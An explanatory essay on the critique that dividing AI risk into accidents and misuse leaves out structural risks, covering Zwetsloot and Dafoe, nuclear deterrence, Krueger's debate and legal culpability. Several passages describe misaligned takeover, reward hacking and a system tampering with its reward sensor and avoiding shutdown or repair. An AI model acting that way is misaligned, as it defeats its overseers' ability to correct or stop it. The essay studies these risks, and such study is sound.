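# The structural-risk critique of dividing AI danger into accidents and misuse

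## The basic terms and where the accident and misuse categories came from

The dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) are commonly divided into accidents and misuse. Accident risk is harm from an AI system behaving in ways its developers or users did not intend, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits a cyclist. Misuse risk is harm from a person or group deliberately using an AI system to do damage, such as when a fraudster clones a manager's voice and talks a clerk into transferring money. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called this division the prevailing approach in the field and argued that it leaves out harm arising from competition and incentives. Critics have since extended this objection to numerical estimates of AI catastrophe. When estimates attribute most of the risk to AI systems seizing control, these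 critics suspect that the two-way division is part of the reason.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not want it to pursue. For example, an office robot rewarded for seeing no mess might learn to switch off its camera. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with unwanted goals gain lasting control over humanity, for instance by copying themselves to computers that nobody can shut down and then seizing power grids and weapons. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a world dictatorship that nobody could remove, even if everyone survived its founding.

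An existential catastrophe differs from other disasters, however large, because by definition there is no recovery from it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the lesser term "catastrophic" once a risk affects about a tenth of the world's population. One of their historical examples is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, but Europe recovered.

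The remaining term is allocation, the way an estimate divides total AI risk among causes such as takeover, misuse and war. A forecaster might, for instance, attribute most of the risk to takeover and a fifth of it to misuse. A worked example comes at the end.

### A funder's vocabulary

The division into accidents and misuse is older than the two papers that did most to define the categories. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a brief 2015 survey by staff of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), named two sources of danger, "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents". Its example of misuse was turning the technology into a weapon or a tool of social control. Its example of an accident was someone creating an extremely powerful AI agent whose values conflict with humanity's interests.

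Even this early survey included a concern that fits neither category very well. If one country expects another to automate its military strategy, that expectation could unsettle nuclear deterrence even if nobody attacks and nothing malfunctions. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to the organisation, thought the military uses of advanced AI might be among the most serious and least studied risks. The survey discussed the problem under peace, security and privacy, alongside surveillance and cyberattacks.

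A year later Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (a post for the same organisation), divided the risks into misuse risks, accident risks and "other risks". The third class covered changes that come from the widespread use of AI rather than from any particular accident or misuse, and his main example was automation making inequality worse. He tentatively favoured putting less effort into this class because he thought such harms would probably develop slowly enough for people to respond, were less likely to reach the scale of a global catastrophe, and already received somewhat more attention. He added that this judgement could easily change.

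The narrowing to two categories was, at least here, a deliberate choice of priorities that Karnofsky argued for. But the class he set aside was mostly about jobs. Competition between developers, which matters far more to the later critics, appears in his post's discussion of accidents, where he says that institutions racing to deploy powerful systems may take too few precautions. He treated racing as something that makes accidents more likely rather than as a danger of its own.

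### Accidents as a research problem

The standard definition of an accident comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a real-world AI system badly. Public debate had concentrated on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, which they thought led to imprecise speculation. They wanted to give machine-learning researchers problems they could run experiments on straight away.

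Amodei and colleagues classify accidents by the step of the design process that goes wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour and that the system is trained to maximise. A cleaning robot that scores points only for speed and tidiness will knock over a vase in its way (a negative side effect), or will hide the mess under something it cannot see through (reward hacking). In other cases the designer knows the right behaviour but cannot practically check it often, a problem they call scalable oversight. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask the staff about every object on the floor. Or the objective may be correct but the learning may go wrong. A robot experimenting with ways to mop might put a wet mop into an electrical socket, and habits that were safe in an office might be dangerous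 on a factory floor.

The remedies are technical, as the treatment of side effects shows. One could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings by subtracting from its score a distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the room, *s*ᵢ, and its state at the start, *s*₀. Amodei and colleagues point out that such a robot would also resist changes made by others, since those increase the distance too. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box can cause harm. They also suggest learning the penalty from many tasks, limiting the robot's potential influence, and leaving it uncertain about its own objective.

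The paper does not address why a company might install a badly tested robot, and was not meant to. It lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as neighbouring subjects, each with its own literature. "Abuse" here means people using machine-learning systems to attack or harm others. Accidents are therefore one of seven subjects, and the paper does not divide AI danger into two categories.

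### Misuse as a security problem

The counterpart for misuse was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report with twenty-six authors that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) defined malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They thought that unintended harms such as algorithmic bias had received more attention than deliberate ones, and they addressed policymakers as much as researchers. They hardly discussed superintelligence, because they considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

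Their central argument is that AI reduces the labour an attack requires. A fraudulent e-mail tailored to one victim works better than a generic one, but somebody has to research the victim and write it, which limits how many people an attacker can target. A system that does both removes this limit, so more people can mount such attacks, more often and against more targets. Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks that no human could carry out unaided, such as steering a swarm of thousands of small drones, and they expected AI-assisted attacks in general to be better aimed and harder to trace.

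Their proposals came largely from computer security. They proposed that developers employ people to attack their own systems and find the weaknesses first, and that researchers who discover a flaw have a confidential way to report it. They raised the possibility of assessing some research for risk before publication, and of offering powerful tools through a central provider instead of releasing them outright. They also asked whether governments could monitor the hardware, data and talent that go into AI. Most of these measures presuppose an adversary, because they either keep a capability from an attacker or make an attack less effective.

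Brundage and colleagues excluded from their report indirect effects such as mass unemployment, as well as dangers from the interaction of actors who mean no harm. They gave two examples of the latter, a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups and conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act so fast. They called such threats "real, important, and urgent". Allan Dafoe was one of the report's twenty-six authors, and his essay with Zwetsloot a year later took up much of what the report had left out.

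There is little basis for blaming either paper for the idea that accidents and misuse cover all the dangers of AI. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, one of his 2016 co-authors, worked on both papers, and the limits of each are stated plainly in the text. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the habit, which they found in introductory discussions of AI and in comments by scholars and journalists, of treating these two research agendas as a complete account of the dangers.

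### Why a deliberate takeover counts as an accident

A misaligned takeover is classed as an accident because the people who built the system did not intend the outcome, whatever the system was aiming at. The label puzzles most newcomers because the AI system in such a takeover acts on purpose. It may plan for months, conceal what it is doing and defeat people who try to stop it.

The usage goes back to how the scenario was first argued. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that manages a factory, receives the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts the Earth into paperclips. Open Philanthropy recommended the book in 2015 and described its subject as "a particular kind of accident risk". The survey adds that the imagined machine pursues exactly the goal its programmers gave it, so the fault lies in the goal rather than in any misunderstanding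 by the machine.

Karnofsky's version shows more clearly how an ordinary design error could grow into something worse. Engineers train a system by sending it a reward signal, as when a program learns to play video games by trying to raise the score. Inside a game, the system can only raise the score by playing better. A more capable system acting in the real world could instead tamper with the sensor that reports the reward so that it always shows the maximum. It would then have a reason to avoid being switched off or repaired, because either would end the reward. Tampering with the sensor is a correct solution by the terms of the system's training. The system might also not find this solution until it had become sophisticated enough and had seen enough of the world, so earlier tests would show nothing wrong.

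The vase and the takeover can therefore be placed on one scale, because both begin with an objective that fails to capture what the designer wanted. They differ in how capable the system is. Before turning to their cleaning robot, Amodei and colleagues made the same connection by citing misspecified objectives in superintelligent agents as the extreme case in public discussion of accidents.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complained that the word "accident" makes an obvious danger sound unforeseeable and excuses the people who ran the risk. Several readers replied that it does neither. Rohin Shah noted that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes said he needed the word because newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume that some villain must have ordered it, and he wanted a way to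 say that nobody did. Rob Bensinger argued that it is also an accident if a would-be dictator builds an AI to seize power and it does not obey him, since what the man wanted has no effect on what happens.

These replies defend the label well enough as a statement about intention, but they defend the division into accidents and misuse less well. Byrnes granted that if two countries each deployed AI to win a war and humanity died in the crossfire, he would not necessarily call it misuse, even though the systems may have done what the generals asked.

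The vocabulary has since changed, which makes older and newer estimates awkward to compare. The same takeover scenario that counted as an accident in 2016 would count as misalignment in 2025. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk on Open Philanthropy's work, already distinguished "misalignment risks", meaning doubts about whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, from "strategic risks", which concern how influential actors respond to advanced AI. Grey and Segerie's main categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. They list accidents, along with competitive pressure, among the factors that make every other risk worse.

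### How an allocation works

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 10%. She divides those ten percentage points by sorting the futures in which it happens according to the last step in each. She assigns six points to misaligned takeover, two to misuse, one to war between states armed with AI, and one to everything else. The parts add up to the total because she puts each future in only one category.

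Suppose that in four of her six takeover points, the developer knew its system was poorly tested but released it anyway because a rival was about to release one first. If a questionnaire had a row for competition between developers, she might enter those four points there.

| Cause | Points, sorted by last step | Points, with a row for competition |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 6 | 2 |
| Competition between developers | no such row | 4 |
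| Misuse | 2 | 2 |
| War | 1 | 1 |
| Everything else | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Her beliefs about the future are the same in both columns, but takeover falls from 60% of the risk to 20%. A reader who funds work on the category with the largest share would choose technical research on misalignment from the first column and agreements between developers from the second.

The categories could also change what she believes, not just how she records it. Perhaps she never considered that people might gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in government and the economy, because no row prompted her to. If she had, she might have added two percentage points, for a total of 12%.

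She may instead have considered every route she could think of and concluded, for reasons unrelated to the questionnaire, that takeover is the most likely to end in something permanent. Takeover would then keep its place however she redrew the rows, as long as she still sorted by the last step.

The division into accidents and misuse may affect the numbers, either by moving probability between rows or by hiding some of it. A large share for takeover is not enough by itself to tell whether either happened, since a forecaster could reach the same six points with or without these effects.

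## The 2019 argument that accidents and misuse leave out structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their essay in February 2019 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They wrote it for AI policymakers, and much of it is about where policymakers should look for remedies.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe begin by observing that the accident and misuse categories both focus on the last link in a causal chain, the person or system that directly caused the harm. The remedies then apply to that link as well. They list ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culpable individuals. They argue that the chain is often much longer and offers many earlier points at which to intervene.

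Both categories also encourage the analyst to assume that most of the danger would disappear if one agent behaved differently. The analyst imagines a malicious person with different motives or without access to the tool in cases of misuse, and a more patient, competent or cautious engineer in cases of accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same despite such a change. If one company holds back a risky product, for example, a rival may sell it instead. In these situations, policymakers have to change the conditions that everyone faces, because changing one agent's behavior does little to reduce the risk.

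Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the comparison of an avalanche. An investigator can look for the skier who set it off, but it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep, since the next skier might have set it off too.

They call this approach the structural perspective. It explains a risk by the incentives and environment that push even competent, well-meaning actors toward harm. A risk is structural when these matter more than any one actor's malice or error, although people dispute where the boundary lies. In practice, taking this perspective means asking whether a new technology makes defensive preparations hard to tell from offensive ones, creates a trade-off between a system's safety and its performance, or makes a contest look as if the winner will take everything.

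Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to add these questions to the two older categories, and they credited work on accidents and misuse with starting a useful discussion. In his slides from the same year, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe likewise listed eight "structural sources of risk" alongside accidents and misuse, including unclear responsibility, irreversible achievements and competitive incentives.

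### Railways and the war of 1914

Their historical example is the First World War, which, on a prominent reading, the European railway system helped to cause. Armies travelled to the front by train on interlocking schedules, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. As a result, governments that thought they were defending themselves set off a general war. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended. In *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for Britain's National Archives, Derrick quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's extreme version of this reading, in which railway timetables "imposed" the war on Europe's statesmen.

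Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still debate the role of the railways. *New Light on 1914?*, a forum by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), illustrates the debate. In it, Trachtenberg explains that Germany could mobilise faster than Russia, and that its Schlieffen Plan relied on this lead to defeat France in the west before facing a fully mobilised Russian army in the east. Every day of Russian preparation shortened the lead. In late July 1914 Russia began preparing in secret, the Germans found out, and their generals pressed for action.

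Trachtenberg considers it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilisation cut off a negotiation that would normally have produced a settlement. He warns against taking this too far, because the military measures had frightened governments into negotiating. He thinks Russia took military action too quickly and British diplomacy was too slow, and that events could easily have gone differently. He also cites General Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilisation section in 1914 and later wrote that different Russian military leaders could have avoided war at that time.

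Other scholars emphasize deliberate choice more. In the same forum, Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it wanted to fight before Russia became too strong. Schuker takes a similar position. Lieber, in *The New History of World War I* (2007), holds that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open" to dominate the continent. He denies that they lost control of events or attacked out of fear that their enemies would move first. Snyder and Lieber continued that dispute in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008).

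Several accounts fall in between. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, grants that railways did not lead directly to war but finds that they sped up international competition. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, blames the belief, common among soldiers and civilians, that the attacker had the advantage. Lebow (2014), in *What can international relations theory learn*, notes that leaders tended to exaggerate their constraints. *War Planning* casts doubt on the rigid timetable itself, describing much of the planning as murky work by anxious people who reversed themselves at the last minute. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, no interpretation has prevailed for long.

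It is therefore safer to use the railways to illustrate the mechanism than to prove that it caused this war. If Copeland and Lieber are right, 1914 is closer to misuse, because a government chose the war. If Trachtenberg is right, mobilisation schedules raised the danger but individual decisions still mattered, so the war is a poor example of a risk that stays the same whatever one agent does.

The structure may itself result from someone's earlier choices, a complication Jervis raises in his introduction to the forum. He teaches his students the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who each choose rationally both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Occasionally a student asks, "Who put the people in this situation?" Jervis thinks this is a good question because one government's moves change the conditions that the others face.

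### Influence in both directions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask both how AI affects structure and how structure affects AI. AI affects structure when it changes political, social or economic conditions in ways that pressure decision-makers to take risks. For instance, AI may strengthen cyber attackers more than defenders, which would give states more reason to break into one another's networks early and to escalate quickly in a crisis. In the essay's economic examples, AI favours big companies and may produce monopolies if it brings increasing returns to scale, and people lose jobs if AI makes machines a cheaper substitute for workers.

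Structure affects AI when existing conditions shape how people build and use it, including in cases that first look like simple accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. They trace the car's disabled emergency brake to career and market pressures. They find the same pattern between states. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed".

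Legislatures, regulators and courts can change incentives for all companies in a country at once. No such authority exists between countries, so competing countries have to agree among themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as evidence that states sometimes reach such agreements.

### Nuclear deterrence as the main example

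The essay's most developed example of AI changing structure concerns nuclear weapons. A state deters a nuclear attack mainly through its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike. Submarines in the deep ocean and missiles on trucks serve this purpose well because they are hard to find, which protects them from a first strike.

If AI could search satellite images and sonar recordings well enough to find hidden nuclear forces, a government that feared losing its own would have a reason to use them early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. The resulting war might involve no autonomous weapons, malfunction or misuse of AI, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe would still say that AI had raised the risk of it. They left open how plausible the scenario is.

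Later analysis has mostly emphasised how hard a disarming strike would be. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, went through the problem weapon by weapon. Radar hardly works through seawater, so searchers depend on sound, which the ocean distorts and background noise hides. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors that pick up steel hulls, and satellites that look for wakes. But the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine underwater as a decoy. The attacker would also need to find every submarine at once, because one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

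Missile trucks look more exposed, since AI is well suited to picking them out of a mass of satellite images. But netting over the roads, dummy launchers and faster driving would cheaply increase an attacker's doubts. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that no state can rehearse such a strike against the real targets. They mention one period, between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines rather well, though never well enough for a disarming strike. Their main reservation is that a very sudden advance in AI might leave rivals no time to adapt.

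AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* is more pessimistic about what a large lead in AI could do, but its list of requirements is also long. The attacker must simultaneously prevent the victim from launching on warning (retaliating before the first warhead lands), destroy all the submarines within minutes, and deal with the mobile launchers.

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied nuclear arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term. They say smaller forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. They also think China is probably building up its nuclear forces partly because it worries about advanced American conventional weapons.

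In the structural argument, a government's fears can matter more than its rival's real abilities, and uncertainty affects the two sides differently. An attacker who is 90% sure of destroying every submarine will probably hold back because of the other 10%, but a defender may be badly frightened by even a 10% chance that its rival can do this. The fear of a first strike can therefore be dangerous even if launching one would be reckless. The SIPRI researchers say that the perception of vulnerability can create pressure to act first in a crisis, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) also lists perceptions among the ways AI may affect deterrence. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, similarly writes that reliable detection of submerged submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

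A frightened government could instead build more submarines or decoys, or scatter its missiles, which may lead to an arms race without an early strike. This response seems more likely in peacetime, when there is time to build. The pressure to strike first arises in a crisis, and experts have to judge how strong it would be from limited information, because details of the forces are secret.

Some routes to war require no breakthrough in finding submarines. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* names arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed, and predicts that humans will keep the launch decision throughout. Chernavskikh and Palayer worry about software that advises commanders, because people tend to accept a computer's output without checking it and faster warfare leaves them less time to check. These dangers are partly ordinary accidents, since the software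 may be wrong, but the pressure to rely on it anyway is structural.

### Dafoe's three perspectives and five pathways

In a 2020 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe applied the argument to existential risk. He distinguished three ways of picturing advanced AI. From the superintelligence perspective, the concern is that an AI agent vastly more capable than any human could threaten human control and survival. From the ecology perspective, the future contains a diverse population of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. From the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and even mundane systems can change the economy, politics and war.

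Dafoe considers all three perspectives useful and compatible. He thinks that most analysts who take the superintelligence perspective understand risk as accident or misuse, and that the other two perspectives make structural risks easier to see. He compares AI to the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to blame any one person or group for these harms. Bombers are a less clear example because someone orders each raid, though no single person decided that wars would include them.

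He then lists five pathways that the ecology and general-purpose-technology perspectives bring out.

| Pathway | What AI could change | Where it could lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear instability | Better sensors, cyberweapons and autonomous weapons | Nuclear war |
| Power transitions and turbulence | The balance between states, and between attack and defence | War among the major powers, and less cooperation against global risks |
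| Inequality, job losses and authoritarianism | Winner-take-all markets, less need for workers, cheaper surveillance | Lasting totalitarian rule, or less competent government |
| Weaker public reasoning | More manipulation and polarisation | Democracies that handle advanced AI badly |
| Value erosion | More reason to sacrifice values in order to compete | Lock-in of bad values |

Lock-in means a situation that can no longer be reversed, whether or not anyone chose it. Some of these pathways could end directly in an existential catastrophe. Others are risk factors, which make a catastrophe more likely without being its final cause. For example, political polarisation would not itself destroy humanity's future, but it might lead democracies to regulate AI so poorly that a takeover became more likely. Classifying catastrophes only by their final cause leaves out such factors.

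Dafoe gives reasons to study the five pathways but no probabilities for them, so his essay cannot show that they deserve a larger share of a risk estimate than takeover. He thinks takeover attracts attention partly because people can describe concretely how it would happen.

### Whether the last link is the wrong place to act

Acting on the last cause of a harm can still be worthwhile when many earlier causes contributed to it. A car crash has a long history behind it, for example, and good brakes still help. The choice of where to act should depend on how much each possible intervention would reduce the risk, and on the money and effort it would take.

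The 2019 essay also does not distinguish acting late in the causal chain from acting on a single agent. An example shows the difference. Suppose that two hostile states face twenty possible triggers for war in a year, such as border clashes and false alarms, and that each independently has a 5% chance of starting one. The probability of war is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Removing one trigger would lower it only to 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. This is the avalanche case, in which stopping one skier hardly helps. Reducing the tension between the states enough to halve each trigger's chance of starting a war would lower the probability to about 40%.

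Now suppose they leave the tension alone but require several people to confirm any launch, which stops nine in ten of the triggers that would otherwise have led to war. The chance per trigger falls to 0.5%, and the probability of war falls to about 10%. This measure does better than reducing the tension because it works at the last link, which every trigger has to pass through. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument is convincing where the last link is one of many interchangeable triggers, but much less so where all the paths to disaster meet at the same point.

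SIPRI's researchers use the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who chose not to report what turned out to be a false alarm of a nuclear attack, to show the value of human judgement late in the process. They suggest several layers of human authorisation as one way to reduce the risk.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe could answer that structural pressure also weakens safeguards. Confirming a launch takes time, and a state that fears losing its missiles may decide it cannot wait. According to SIPRI's report on governance, states have discussed keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions, but the prospect of a strategic advantage may still lead them to use AI more deeply. The layers may also fail together, for instance if everyone who must confirm a launch trusts the same faulty warning system. If the safeguard in the example stopped only half of the triggers, it would do no better than reducing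 the tension.

Dafoe makes the inference more carefully in his 2020 essay. He writes that policies to reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy. This compares the returns on two investments, so the late treatment could still be the better one in some cases. He also writes that the more the risk comes from a superintelligent agent that improves itself rapidly and soon, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the cutting edge of AI and work with the few groups most likely to build such an agent.

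Even then, he thinks competition matters. He regards managing the race between developers and improving technical safety as partial substitutes, so progress on one reduces the need for the other. If three companies were close to building such a system, persuading one of them to wait might change little. A safety method practical enough for all three to adopt would act at the last step in the causal chain and would not depend on any one company's restraint.

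## Whether structural risk is a separate category or a way of looking at every risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structure a perspective, but in the same essay they wrote of "structural risks" as if these were a separate category. Later writers have followed one usage or the other. The choice matters to anyone who estimates what percentage of AI risk comes from each source, because they can give structural risk its own percentage only if it is a separate category.

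*AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) is an early example of the category reading. It defines systemic risks as those that "do not stem from either accidents or malicious use", and it counts the race between companies and countries to develop AI as one of them. On the perspective reading, the race makes accidents, misuse and wars more likely, so it would not be listed as a separate risk.

### Structure as a perspective

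Sam Clarke, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out the view that structural risk is a way of looking at every risk in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written with Jess Whittlestone. They had noticed that people used "structural risk" for different ideas, and were themselves confused about its boundaries. If a developer skimps on safety mechanisms for commercial reasons and its system then fails, the failure is an accident with a structural cause, and it is unclear which category it belongs in.

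They found it less confusing to treat structure only as a way of examining a risk. On this view, asking what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural makes no sense, because one can look for the incentives behind any risk. They suggest asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures. In a footnote, they allow that a writer could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as the writer says so and accepts that the category's boundaries are vague.

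Clarke and Whittlestone still found it useful to distinguish two groups of risks, which match the two directions of influence in the 2019 essay. The first is AI risks with structural causes. For example, researchers gain reputation by publishing, which spreads language models that other people use to produce misinformation. The second is risks that hardly look like AI risks but that AI makes worse, such as faster progress in biotechnology that gives dangerous tools to people who would misuse them. Both examples involve malice, so they are also cases of misuse. But the best reason for having a third category is that each group also includes cases with neither malice nor incompetence, such as companies gradually handing control to AI systems because they could not otherwise compete.

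Clarke later doubted that the abstraction was needed at all. The post had said that one could also call the 2018 Uber crash an accident, and a commenter objected that the engineers had chosen to make the car look good at the expense of safety. Clarke agreed that it was not simply an accident, and added that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. One could name each risk after whatever it is mostly due to, but Clarke thought it unclear what "mostly" means. The usual definition of structural risk has the same problem, because it gives no way to measure whether incentives matter more than malice or error.

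Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a sharper test. It counts a harm as structural only if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. This removes the word "mostly", but it would probably also exclude the Uber crash, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structure affecting AI, because the car detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to have worked if the engineers had left it on.

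### Kilian's three-part category

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, calls structural risks "a distinct category" and divides them by what comes first in the causal chain. In "antecedent structural causes", an existing norm or incentive leads to a dangerous use of AI. For instance, software developers' strong custom of publishing their work could lead them to release a powerful model before anyone has found its flaws. In "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first and changes society, as when social media algorithms steer users towards more extreme content.

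These two parts follow Clarke's two groups. Kilian adds "deleterious feedback loops", in which each side's response makes the other's worse. In the rivalry between the United States and China, for example, China removed barriers between civilian research and its military, which increased American distrust. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to Kilian, the restrictions created a black market in chips and sped up China's chip production, and mutual distrust encourages further risk-taking and investment.

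Kilian's classification overlaps with accidents and misuse. Its examples of AI-system causes include someone using AI to design a biological weapon, and a drug-discovery system that people deliberately repurposed to generate thousands of chemical weapon variants in under six hours. Kilian argues that AI makes such weapons accessible to many more people, which is a change in structure, but each attack would still be misuse. The classification's three parts also overlap, since Kilian says that all structural risks involve feedback loops and calls the question of what comes first "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem".

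Later in the paper, Kilian concedes that structural risks "can be framed more clearly as a perspective", citing Clarke. The classification is therefore more useful as a list of mechanisms to look for than as a list of risks to add up. Kilian mostly uses it this way, tracing how trust, power and incentives affect individuals, companies and states, and looking for points where a government could intervene.

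Kilian also names Clarke and David Krueger as researchers who hold that most AI risks are inherently structural. This is accurate for Krueger but not for Clarke, who had rejected the question of what proportion of risks are structural.

### Krueger's attack on "accident vs. misuse"

In his 2023 post, Krueger wrote that "the large majority" of existential risk from AI is structural, and compared it to climate change. He added that structural risk can include risk from out-of-control AI. A misaligned takeover is structural in his sense if developers cut corners because they were racing, and he found such pressures even in the scenarios of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that a misaligned AI would kill everyone. Krueger's claim is therefore compatible with an estimate that attributes most of the risk to misaligned takeover, because both may describe the same futures.

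Krueger argued that "accident" excuses developers and that "misuse" misdescribes them too, because it suggests they intended the harm, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. He expects any technology that can do great harm to outsiders to be deployed recklessly unless governments regulate it. His main objection was to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only options.

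Several others, like Rohin Shah with his Boeing example, defended "accident" by pointing to how engineers use it. John Wentworth associated the word with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", and thought industrial accidents usually happen this way. Erich Grunewald noted that in aviation the word covers every such loss, although everyone knows some planes will crash.

Specialists in safety engineering use "accident" in much the same way. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, says that these specialists generally distinguish undesired outcomes, including accidents, from hazards, which are the conditions that can lead to those outcomes. Pressure to release a product early would be a hazard, and the resulting failure would be an accident. Under this usage, an event can be an accident and also have a structural explanation.

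Olivier Coutu replied that people in road safety are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is to blame. Steven Byrnes found this connotation bizarre but accepted that some readers hear it, and said he would add a brief clarification in future. Krueger maintained that people who say "accident" often then reason as if nobody could have foreseen the outcome.

Shah also turned the complaint against Krueger's own term, saying that to him "structural", rather than "accident", suggests no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point about rhetoric, but replied that "accident" leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. Both may be right, since Shah's point is about blame and Krueger's is about remedies. For example, a company can be at fault for giving in to pressure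 that a regulator should have removed.

Evan Murphy suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence". Rob Bensinger worried that researchers who did not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was meant for someone else. He also thought such words would shift attention from the AI's properties to its developers' psychology. He objected to "accident" because it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

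Byrnes then asked whether Krueger would be satisfied if writers replaced "accident" with a phrase for something that the people who started the AI had not specifically intended. Krueger said no, partly because the phrase implies that there is one AI that somebody starts. He also doubted that intentions are definite enough to sort every case. He said it would be odd to claim, in Byrnes's example of a war fought with AI, that the designers had intended humanity's death.

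Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse are a poor dichotomy for existential risk, but he regarded the unclear cases as exceptions. When an AI seeks power and kills everyone, the outcome is plainly unintended. The dispute about words thus reflects a disagreement about what is likely to happen. Dividing risks by intention nearly always works for someone who expects a single system to escape control, but it fails more often for someone who expects harm from many interacting systems and organisations.

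### The legal scale from intent to accident

Seb Farquhar suggested that the events Krueger had in mind lie between accident and misuse, because they are negligent but not intended. Criminal law has terms for such cases. A commenter on Clarke's post proposed these terms as a better classification, and Krueger's post included a slide on culpability adapted from Hal Ashton. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains the culpability scale in detail. The table applies a simplified version of it to one hypothetical blackout caused by an AI system.

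| Degree of fault | Meaning | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | The person acts in order to cause the harm | Built the system to cut off a city's power |
| Oblique intent | The harm is a side effect that the person knows is virtually certain | Sold the system for profit, knowing it would almost certainly cut off the power |
| Recklessness | The person knowingly takes an unreasonable risk | Released it despite knowing of a one-in-ten chance of a blackout |
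| Negligence | The person should have known of the risk | Skipped tests that would have revealed the fault |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected the person to know | Ran every reasonable test and found nothing |

Ashton's example of oblique intent is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance money. He does not want the passengers to die, but he knows they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes. Oblique intent roughly corresponds to acting "knowingly", the second most serious degree of culpability in the US Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) warns that a narrow notion of intent can label unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects. Krueger made the same point by replying to Byrnes that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

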